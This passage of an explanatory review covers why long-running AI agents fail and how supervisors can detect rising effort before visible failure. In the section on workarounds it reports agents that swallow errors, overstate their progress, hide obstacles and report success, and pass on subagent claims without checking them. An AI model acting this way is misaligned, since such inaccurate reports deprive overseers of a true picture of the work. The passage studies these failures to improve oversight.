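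Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The result is good evidence against cutting an agent's history to save money, but weaker evidence that length is harmless, because compressing the history removed information as well as text. Agents are also more likely to repeat a call when the harness has deleted the record of the first one. In Mittal's tasks, losing information may have hurt the agents more than a shorter history helped them.

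### When errors cause more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a long history from the effect of a history containing mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

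Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Mistakes carried over from earlier turns therefore can't explain this decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfectly accurate. But in both large and small models, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes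 is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning makes failures accelerate even when an agent isn't compensating. A model that starts with a 2% risk of error at each step, and whose risk rises by 2 percentage points after every error, would make on average about 1.7 errors in its first 50 steps and 4.6 in the next 50. Its results would start getting worse with the first error, and extra effort would never keep them normal. Evidence that agents fail more often later in a run is therefore not enough to diagnose decompensation.

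Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

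This seems to conflict with Mittal's finding that a shorter history made matters worse. Both results make sense if the effect depends on what the harness removes. A rule that keeps only the last few turns removes old mistakes, which is useful, but it can also remove facts the agent still needs.

### Sudden drops in longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for where agents break down in more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens a task by inserting steps an agent can't skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. The agents browsed websites, used an operating system, queried databases and controlled simulated robots.

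Success usually held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Web agents reached this drop after very small extensions, while the operating-system and database agents lasted longer. The robot-control agents declined steeply almost from the start.

If each added step had the same chance of success, the overall success rate would fall most, in percentage points, with the first added steps and then more slowly. A flat stretch followed by a steep drop suggests instead that the chance of error per step rises with length.

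This argument works only if every extension adds about the same number of steps. If successive levels of a task instead needed 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, an agent with 98% accuracy per step would succeed 96%, 92%, 85%, 72%, 52% and 27% of the time. A chart by level would show success falling slowly at first and then faster, even though the risk per step never changes. Uneven levels are a less likely explanation for the database tasks, where an extension might add two or three filtering operations.

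Even a real drop would be a difference between tasks of different lengths, so it wouldn't show what happened within a run. One could look for compensation by checking whether agents needed disproportionately more retries to get the same results on tasks just short of the drop as on much easier ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead sorted the failures into seven categories and found that planning errors and forgotten constraints became more important as tasks grew longer. Two human annotators agreed moderately well on a sample of 40 failures (κ = 0.61), and the language model that did the large-scale labelling agreed more closely with one of them (κ = 0.84).

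One of the categories, history error accumulation, is easy to mistake for decompensation. In a database example, an agent builds a table early on and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table and therefore overstates its totals. The results are wrong from the start, though the failure may not be noticed until late. In decompensation, the early results are right, but the effort needed to keep them right is hidden.

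### Faults that stay hidden without compensation

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how long such faults stayed hidden in 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. Half of the faults began in the first 18% of a run. The median gap between a fault's start and its first visible effect was 67% of the run's length.

A long gap like this could be the first phase of decompensation, but the record shows little successful compensation. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the fault.

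In one run the researchers use as an example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent made the damaging mistake early and the task failed much later, but in between the problem did not grow and the agent did not work harder.

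The study's design limits what it can show about compensation, because it includes only failed runs and records the earliest fault in each whose consequences reached the final failure. Faults that agents dealt with successfully would not appear. Another limitation is that a language model, Claude, did the annotation, although the researchers compared its answers with human labels for 88 of the runs. In 37 of those, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

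### Does entropy measure a meltdown?

If agents decompensate, the second phase might look like a meltdown, in which coherent work turns into incoherent behaviour. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to detect such meltdowns automatically. They ran ten openly released models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed episodes.

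The detector measures how varied an agent's recent tool calls are. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the last five calls that used tool *i*, the entropy of those calls is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

The detector reports a meltdown when *H* exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. The rate was 4% for Kimi K2.5 and zero for the other seven models. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were also among the most successful models on these tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and explain it by arguing that stronger models try more complicated strategies, which sometimes become unmanageable.

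The formula suggests a simpler explanation. With only five calls, entropy can take just seven values, and these examples cover five of them:

| Last five tool calls | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 | No |
| read, write, run, read, write | 1.52 | No |
| list, read, write, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |
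| list, read, search, write, run | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent exceeds the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. The fourth row could be an ordinary repair, in which the agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the output. If the agent's earlier calls were less varied, the detector will report a meltdown.

The detector misses pure loops, because five identical calls score zero. It ignores what the agent asks each tool to do, so reading five different files scores the same as reading one file five times. Khanal and colleagues describe spiralling agents as calling one tool repeatedly with small variations, but that behaviour lowers the entropy. Exact loops were unlikely to appear anyway, because the harness ended a run when an agent made the same call three times within six steps.

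The researchers set the threshold from 1,590 runs on short tasks. They have not yet published a test of the detector against runs that people labelled as meltdowns. Until they do, the 19% figure is better evidence of DeepSeek V3 using a wide range of tools than of it becoming incoherent. The strongest models may score highest because they use more of the available tools.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than a fixed chance of error would predict. They treat long tasks as about four times the length of short ones, so a model's success rate on long tasks should be its rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. One of their two examples is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. The rule predicts 33.0% on long tasks, but it solved only 22.2%. When we apply the same rule to all ten models, however, eight did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example,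 should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5%, but it solved 84.8% of long tasks. The average success rate also did not fall between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%).

The comparison is rough because the researchers grouped tasks by how long they take people, and some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. Still, the results give little support to the claim that failure generally accelerates. Some of the extra failures on longer tasks also came very early. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. These early stops are hard to reconcile with a long period of successful compensation.

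### Longer tasks, same question

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs.

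In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

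These gains fit either model of failure. If errors simply add up, with a fixed success rate *p* per step, an agent reaches a 50% chance of failure after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% moves that point from 69 steps to 693 without changing the way the agent fails. If agents decompensate, one that can absorb more work per step will also last longer before it collapses.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that METR's data fitted a constant hazard. In 2026 he concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, which would be the reverse of decompensation. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the shape of METR's curve alone can't support this conclusion, because the curve combines tasks of different difficulty.

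For example, suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a 10% risk of failure at every step, and the other half are easy, with a 1% risk. At step 1 the average risk is 5.5%. After 40 steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average risk for the remaining runs is about 1.2%. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. For the same reason, it could seem to fall even if it rose during each task.

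Running each task more than once can show whether the hazard is constant or rising. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If it rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours. Zhao made this comparison with METR's repeated runs, pairing runs from different batches so that a shared technical problem would not distort the result. In METR's older data, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer data, three of the five models that allowed this comparison did. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs on tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer data clearly showed a rising hazard.

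The analysis also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder in other ways, the same pattern could appear without any change in risk during a run. Zhao recommends repeated tests on shortened versions of the same task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open question.

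### Where compensation does appear

In ScrambleToolBench, Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every episode when the names of its tools kept changing, but it took 67% more actions. This is the clearest sign of hidden compensation, and it resembles the first phase of decompensation.

The benchmark doesn't show the second phase, because it changed the same number of names each time instead of increasing the disturbance. Completion rates collapsed when the researchers added timeouts and time limits, but that test combined several difficulties at once, so the result doesn't show that any one agent gradually ran out of ways to cope.

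The other studies show decline without hidden compensation. Most of Mittal's results are consistent with errors that simply add up, and Sinha and colleagues show that errors can also make further errors more likely. HORIZON and the hidden-chain task contain sudden drops that might be decompensation, but neither study measured whether agents had to work harder before the drop. Zhao found evidence of rising risk but did not measure this either.

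A better test would run the earlier import agent example as an experiment in which the damage to the records grows by a known amount with every batch. If the agent's errors simply add up, correct batches should take about the same number of actions throughout, and a higher limit on actions should make no difference. Long simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending business, come closer to these conditions because unsolved problems can pile up.

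## How can a supervisor tell that an agent is running out of ways to cope?

In the first phase of decompensation, an agent's results stay normal while the effort behind them rises, so a supervisor has to watch the effort for warning signs. A test suite doesn't measure it. If an agent has a limit of 100 steps, a bug fix that takes 95 steps passes the same tests as one that takes 5, even though the agent was close to failing.

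Waiting for a visible failure also makes it harder for a person to take over. Suppose a coding agent reaches its step limit halfway through converting a shop's database. The engineer who inherits the work finds some tables in the old format and some in the new, a history that the harness has compressed several times, and unexplained temporary fixes. They have to make sense of this while the shop is offline. The agent could have paused forty steps earlier, while the database was still intact, and described what was going wrong.

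### Workarounds that hide trouble

Coding agents can also keep results looking normal without solving the problem. An agent may write code that ignores an error (programmers call this swallowing it), uses a default value when the real one is missing, or adds a special case for the one input that fails a test. Some workarounds are good design. A weather app that shows yesterday's forecast when the network is down is better than one that crashes, as long as it labels the forecast as old.

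Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives an example of a swallowed error. A function tries to save some data. If the save fails, it logs a warning but still returns the status "ok", so the rest of the program continues as if the data were safe. A test will also pass, unless it makes the save fail or checks that the data arrived.

Parris built a scanner for this and related patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. This is weak evidence that agents hide failures more often than people do, because Parris was testing his own tool, the files came from different projects, and some of the patterns the scanner flags are intentional. He suggests that training causes the habit, since people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a degraded result, but comparing finished files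 can't test that explanation.

When a language model looked for the same problems, it reported about one for every 44 that the scanner found. Parris thinks the model has the same tendency to suppress failures. But we don't know how many of the findings were real defects, so we can't tell whether the model missed problems or the scanner raised false alarms.

An agent's own progress report can hide trouble as well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims in such reports and finds that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one under review. Another assured the user that a program would start normally, although it had tested the program without its actual services. The percentage covers only false claims,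 so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. The paper also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has delegated work to) without verifying them. A supervisor may therefore receive a confident report that nobody has checked.

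These workarounds differ from real compensation because they take the agent very little effort. An agent that repairs every damaged record works harder as the damage grows, so a supervisor can detect its difficulty by measuring effort. That measurement won't catch an agent that skips damaged records and reports success, so the supervisor also needs an independent check, such as counting the records that reached the database.

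### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured both effort and code quality as agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages. In one, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, then has to extend it to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, fix matches automatically and handle three more languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it later. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

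The average cost of a stage grew 2.2-fold between the first and the last, while the amount of code changed fell from 97.4% of the program's size in the early stages to 29.5% in the late ones. Some of the increase in cost is unavoidable, because a larger program takes longer to read and later requirements may be harder.

The benchmark also measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function *f* has a mass of

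mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC counts the independent paths through the function and SLOC counts its lines of code. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent squeezes its next feature into the large function, which grows to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

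Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code instead of one shared function.

This resembles the first phase of decompensation, except that the results did not stay normal. The pass rate for core tests, which cover what the requirements state explicitly, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and no agent got through every stage of any problem. Cost and failure rose together, so the averages don't show that rising cost gives advance warning. Testing that would require checking whether the runs with the fastest-rising costs were the next to fail.

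Erosion also may not measure how much capacity an agent has left. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models they tested, to avoid a list of bad coding habits. Its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it got fully right also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its cost per stage rose from $1.51 to $1.68. If eroded code had been the main thing holding the agent back, cleaner code should have helped, though the instructions may have interfered with the agent's work in other ways. OpenAI has released newer models since the test.

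### Signals of effort

An agent's effort is informative only relative to its progress, so a supervisor first needs a unit of progress that the agent can't easily fake. A good unit is a record that an independent check has found in the database, not a task that the agent has marked complete. The table lists four signals that a harness can calculate from its log.

| Signal | How to calculate it | Harmless reasons for a bad reading | Evidence from AI agents |
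|---|---|---|---|
| Retries per completed subtask | Failed attempts divided by verified subtasks | An unreliable network | The effort of recovery rose with stress in simulated household tasks |
| Tokens per unit of progress | Tokens used divided by verified units | Harder tasks or a longer history | Cost per stage rose in SlopCodeBench, but success fell at the same time |
| Patches on patches | Share of edits that change the agent's own recent fixes | Planned tidying of the code | Erosion rose in SlopCodeBench, but reducing it did not raise success |
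| Remaining budget | 1 minus effort used divided by the limit | A limit that is too low for the task | Inferred from flight control |

None of this evidence shows that a signal can predict an agent's failure while its results are still normal. The signals in the first three rows, or closely related ones, have at least been measured in agents. The entropy measure of meltdown is not a substitute, because it tracks the variety of tool calls, not the effort behind them.

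### A log in which every test passes

Suppose an agent adds one payment provider to an online shop each day, and the harness allows 80 tool calls per task.

| Day | Tests passed | Tool calls | Failed test runs along the way | Edits to its own earlier fixes | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 20 | 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | All | 25 | 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 3 | All | 31 | 2 | 20% | 61% |
| 4 | All | 39 | 4 | 35% | 51% |
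| 5 | All | 49 | 6 | 45% | 39% |
| 6 | All | 61 | 9 | 60% | 24% |

The number of calls has tripled in six days, growing by about a quarter each day. If that continues, the agent will need 76 calls on day 7 and 95 on day 8, which is over the limit. A supervisor can see the trend in calls by day 4, but can't see the problem in the final test results until the agent exceeds the limit.

The later providers might be harder to add. To find out, the supervisor can give the day 6 task to a fresh agent with a copy of the shop's original code. If the fresh agent needs only 22 calls, most of the extra effort comes from the state of the code, and somebody should clean it up. If it also needs about 60, the task itself is hard, and raising the limit may be right.

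The longer help takes to arrive, the earlier the supervisor should ask for it. If an engineer needs three days' notice, the supervisor has to ask on day 5, while the agent still has 39% of its budget left and every test is passing. A fixed rule such as "call for help at 10%" would trigger too late here.

Now suppose that on day 7 the agent uses only 24 calls and all the tests pass. It may have reorganised the code so that new providers are easy to add, or it may have suppressed the new provider's errors, so that the shop tells customers they have paid when no money has moved. The low number of calls is consistent with both explanations. The supervisor can tell them apart by submitting a payment that ought to fail and checking that the shop reports the failure.

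### Measuring reserve in flight control

Flight-control engineers have turned capacity for manoeuvre into a number. Farjadian, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Flight Control*, a paper that Woods co-wrote, designed a system in which a pilot supervises an autopilot after a fault in the aircraft's actuators, the devices that move its control surfaces. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, set out the measure and tested it with people. The reserve of actuator *i* at time *t* is

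*c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = 1 − |*u<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)| / *u*<sub>max,*i*</sub>

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the control input and *u*<sub>max,*i*</sub> is its limit. At each moment they take the smallest reserve of any actuator. They average this over the period after the fault and compare it with δ, the share of the range that the designers want to keep free. With everything expressed as a fraction of the actuator's range, capacity for manoeuvre (CfM) is

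CfM = rms(min<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) / δ

The root mean square (rms) is the square root of the average of the squared values. If δ is 0.25, CfM is 2 for an actuator working steadily at half its limit, 1 at three quarters of the limit, and 0 at the limit. The "budget left" column in the payment example uses the formula for *c<sub>i</sub>*, with tool calls in place of control input.

The average can hide short periods of saturation, so a supervisor is better off watching the reserve from moment to moment. For example, an actuator that spends half its time at half its limit and half at its full limit has no reserve half the time, yet its rms reserve is 0.35, which gives a CfM of 1.4 and looks comfortable.

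In Farjadian and colleagues' simulation of an F-16 fighter, the system could preserve as much CfM as possible while giving up little of the performance the pilot had asked for, assuming the pilot gave suitable inputs. Eraslan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with ten trained participants, who chose how far to relax the aircraft's goals to spare its actuators. After two successive faults, CfM averaged 1.16 with the participants' inputs, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. A supervisor could relax an AI agent's goal in a similar way, for example by asking the shop agent to support card payments now and leave refunds for later.

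A separate experiment tested when a person should take over completely. Fifteen people, including one pilot, used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on a moving target after the aircraft's response to the controls suddenly changed. An alarm signaled them to take over from a simple autopilot either immediately after the change, 1.1 seconds later, or 5.5 seconds later. The 1.1-second alarm went off when the reserve's smoothed rate of change was more than three standard deviations from its average in normal flight.

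| Time of alarm | Average tracking error | Increase in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 seconds, based on the reserve | 348 | 26 |
| 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | Not reported |

Taking over late was worse than taking over early, and never taking over was worst. The evidence for the reserve-based alarm is less convincing, because its advantage over the immediate alarm in tracking error is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The last column compares the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. With the late alarm, the struggling autopilot was still flying for most of the ten seconds after the fault, so some of the increase with that alarm reflects the delay rather than a rough handover. In a milder version with only three participants, all three alarms led to similar increases, between 196 and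 209.

A large reserve is reassuring only if the work is also getting done. The autopilot working alone had more reserve than any human participant because it wasn't using its actuators effectively to correct the error. Similarly, an agent that gives up after five of its 80 calls has 94% of its budget left.

Another weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that an actuator has a physical limit that engineers can measure, whereas a developer chooses an agent's step limit. The agent may run out of useful things to try at call 30 and achieve nothing in the next 50. Its remaining budget is therefore only an upper bound on its capacity for manoeuvre, which may be much smaller.

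### How much stress can an agent take?

Stress capacity, the measure that *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* proposes, takes more than the budget into account. It starts from five ratios, which cover progress on the task, the number of required conditions met, the cost of recovery, the stability of the agent's decisions and its safety violations. A ratio of at least 1 means that the agent meets the requirement. The operational margin at stress level λ is

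*M<sub>f</sub>*(λ) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*j*=1</sub><sup>*K*</sup> *r*<sub>(*j*)</sub>(λ) − 1

where *r*<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest ratio, *r*<sub>(2)</sub> the next lowest, and so on. Stress runs from 0 to 1, and performance counts as acceptable as long as the margin is not negative.

The choice of *K* can change whether an agent passes. If the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, averaging the lowest two gives a margin of −0.05, so the agent fails. Averaging the lowest three gives +0.03, so it passes, even though it misses one requirement. If that requirement is safety, many people would not call the performance acceptable.

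The researchers compared ten agent designs on 400 simulated household tasks. CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, at 0.85, and AgentEvolver had the lowest, at 0.21. The researchers also measured recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and other work an agent needs to get back on track after a disturbance. CoPAL and Reflexion succeeded about equally often (55.8% and 56.3%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times as high (57.3 against 11.9), a difference that success rates alone don't show.

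Recovery effort also rose with the severity of the disturbance, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This is the best evidence so far that an agent's effort reflects the stress it is under. But effort is a poor way to compare different agents, because its correlation with stress capacity across the ten designs is only about 0.13. AgentEvolver, for example, recovered with fairly little effort but had the lowest capacity. A supervisor should therefore compare an agent's effort with its own earlier effort on similar work.

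Stress capacity is more useful for choosing an agent than for supervising one. A developer can set the stress level, λ, in a simulator, but the stress level of real work isn't known, and the researchers have not yet tested whether their results hold for physical robots.

### Stopping, asking for help or escalating

A warning helps only if the response to it is better than letting the agent continue. In one experiment, the household researchers added a monitor that looked for repeated waiting, near-identical feedback and stalled progress. When it found them, it prompted the agent to take a productive action or stop. The completion score rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost also rose, from 36.7 to 99.6. Another change, which gave the agent hints for recovering from faults, lowered both recovery cost, from 59.1 to 33.7, and the completion score, from 0.887 to 0.819.

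The evidence for asking a person for help is stronger. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' repair tasks, agents with a help tool hit their limits much less often, though they made a few unnecessary handovers. But those agents had already run into an obstacle, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would ask in time if its results were still good and only its effort was rising.

A harness can also escalate, which means passing the task to a stronger and more expensive model. Neither of these studies tested that, but a hypothetical example shows how much false alarms can add to the cost. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are going to fail. An alarm flags 80 of them, along with 135 of the 900 tasks that would have succeeded, so only 37% of its 215 warnings are correct. If the stronger model costs an extra $4 per task and rescues half of the 80, the harness spends $860 to save 40 tasks, or $21.50 each.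 That is worth paying for a tax return but not for renaming photographs.

If a person spent ten minutes on each warning from the same alarm, the reviews would take about 36 hours. Stopping every flagged run would save the resources that 80 failing runs had yet to use, but it would also end 135 runs that would have succeeded. It makes sense to use a sensitive alarm for responses that take little effort, such as saving a copy of the work or asking the agent what is taking so long, and to require stronger evidence before ending the run.

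## Why do agents that share a codebase undo each other's work?

An agent with plenty of steps left can still fail because another agent has changed the code it relies on. Measuring either agent's effort won't reveal this problem, since both may be doing well at their own tasks. Software development is a good setting for studying it because several agents often edit one codebase (all the files that make up a program) at the same time, and researchers can test whether each agent's changes work alone and whether they work together.

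### Conflicts that Git reports and conflicts that it misses

Agents that work in parallel usually each have their own copy of the codebase. A version-control program such as Git merges the copies by comparing them line by line. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the final lines should be.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, illustrate this with a program that sorts a list. One developer asks an agent to ignore capital letters when sorting, while another developer asks a different agent to add an option for descending order. If the original command is `names.sort()`, the agents might replace it like this:

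```python
names.sort(key=str.lower)         # agent A
names.sort(reverse=descending)    # agent B
```

Each version does what its developer wanted, but choosing either one discards the other request. Keeping both lines doesn't help, because the second sort replaces the first one's order. Anyone who knows about both requests can easily write `names.sort(key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, which satisfies both.

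Other conflicts involve different lines, so Git merges the changes and reports nothing. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe such a case in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. A service keeps its prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which is a temporary copy of recently requested prices, and changes the existing update function so that it clears outdated prices from the cache. Agent B, working from the original code, adds a function that changes many prices at once:

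```python
# Agent A
def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = database[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)

# Agent B
def update_many(prices):
    database.update(prices)
```

Agent B's function doesn't clear the cache, because the code it started from had no cache. If a customer looks up an item that costs 100 and the shop then uses the new function to cut the price to 80, the next customer still sees 100. Each agent's change works alone, but the merged program fails because agent A introduced a rule that every price update must clear the cache, and agent B had no way of knowing that. A similar conflict occurs when one agent renames a function that another agent's new code calls.

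### Two developers, two agents

Mediratta and colleagues built a benchmark, ParallACT, to test what happens when two developers, unaware of each other, give separate requests to their own agents. It contains 155 pairs of requests for changes to 11 open-source projects. One request in each pair comes from an existing coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is new. The researchers wrote 27 of the pairs by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128 for them to check.

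In 85 pairs, which the researchers call contradictory, both requests require changes to the same code. The name is slightly misleading, because one program can always satisfy both requests and only the separate solutions conflict. The researchers kept a pair only if its two reference solutions each passed their own tests but failed when merged. In the other 70 pairs, called complementary, one agent's code has to use what the other's produces, so the agents must agree on names and data formats.

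One pair of contradictory requests concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first asks for the function to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True", and the second asks for an option to accept dotted names such as "foo.bar". When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel, one rewrote the body of the function without the option, and the other added the option to the old body. Each change passed its own tests, but no merged version passed both sets. An agent given both requests completed them successfully, and so did agents that took turns.

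Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The researchers merged parallel agents' changes in three ways (joining the edits, using Git, and using a small language model trained to resolve conflicts) and counted a pair as solved if any merged version passed the tests. The last column compares token use on contradictory pairs with that of one agent working on both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Relative token use |
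|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, messages at set points in a shared file | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
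| Parallel, messages at set points through an inbox | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Parallel, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

The fall from 62% to 16% on contradictory pairs is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, the rise from 16% to 26% when agents knew about each other amounts to five pairs and isn't statistically significant. Average success on contradictory pairs also fell from 60% to 19% with three open models (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash). The researchers ran each of these in two harnesses. Anthropic has since released newer models than Opus 4.8.

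Most of the loss came from combining changes that worked alone, rather than from bad code. When the Opus 4.8 agents were unaware of each other, one agent's change passed its own tests in 68% of contradictory pairs and the other's in 92%, so both must have worked alone in at least 60% of pairs. In a further experiment, each agent could run the tests for its own request as it worked. Each then succeeded alone in 98% of pairs, but the merged code passed in only 38%. One agent given both requests and all the tests solved 98%. These failures count as working at cross-purposes because each agent succeeded at its own request but the merged code failed.

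In 53% of failures among complementary pairs, by contrast, the changes merged without a conflict but used inconsistent names, function inputs or data formats. In one pair, the first agent had to add a hardware name for a type of network switch, and the second had to use that name to choose the right software label. The second agent, unaware of the first, created the hardware name itself, and the two changes clashed. When the agents knew about each other, they solved both tasks.

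### Overwriting and restoring

Taking turns removes the need to merge, because the second agent edits the files the first one left. But it also lets the second agent delete the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues measured this by tracking the lines each agent added. They counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the agent taking over removed at least half of the lines the other had added on the previous turn. They counted a four-turn run as a redo if one agent removed at least three of the other's lines and the other restored them on its next turn. For example, if agent A adds 40 lines and agent B deletes 22 of them, the hand-off is an overwrite. If A then restores three of the deleted lines, the run is also a redo.

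On contradictory pairs, 23% of hand-offs were overwrites, compared with 5% on complementary pairs. The first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of two-turn runs with an overwrite and 73% of those without one. Both requests passed in 26% of runs with an overwrite and 55% of those without. The second agent's success rate was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the overwriting and the failures weren't both caused by harder pairs.

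Showing agents the edit history made them undo each other's work more often, although the researchers had expected it to help them preserve that work. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, and redos rose from 15% to 39% of four-turn runs. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents with the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, treated them as a mistaken attempt at it and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and extended it. The history also made deleted code easier to recover. Agents used Git commands to bring back earlier versions in 31% of redos with the history and 7% without it.

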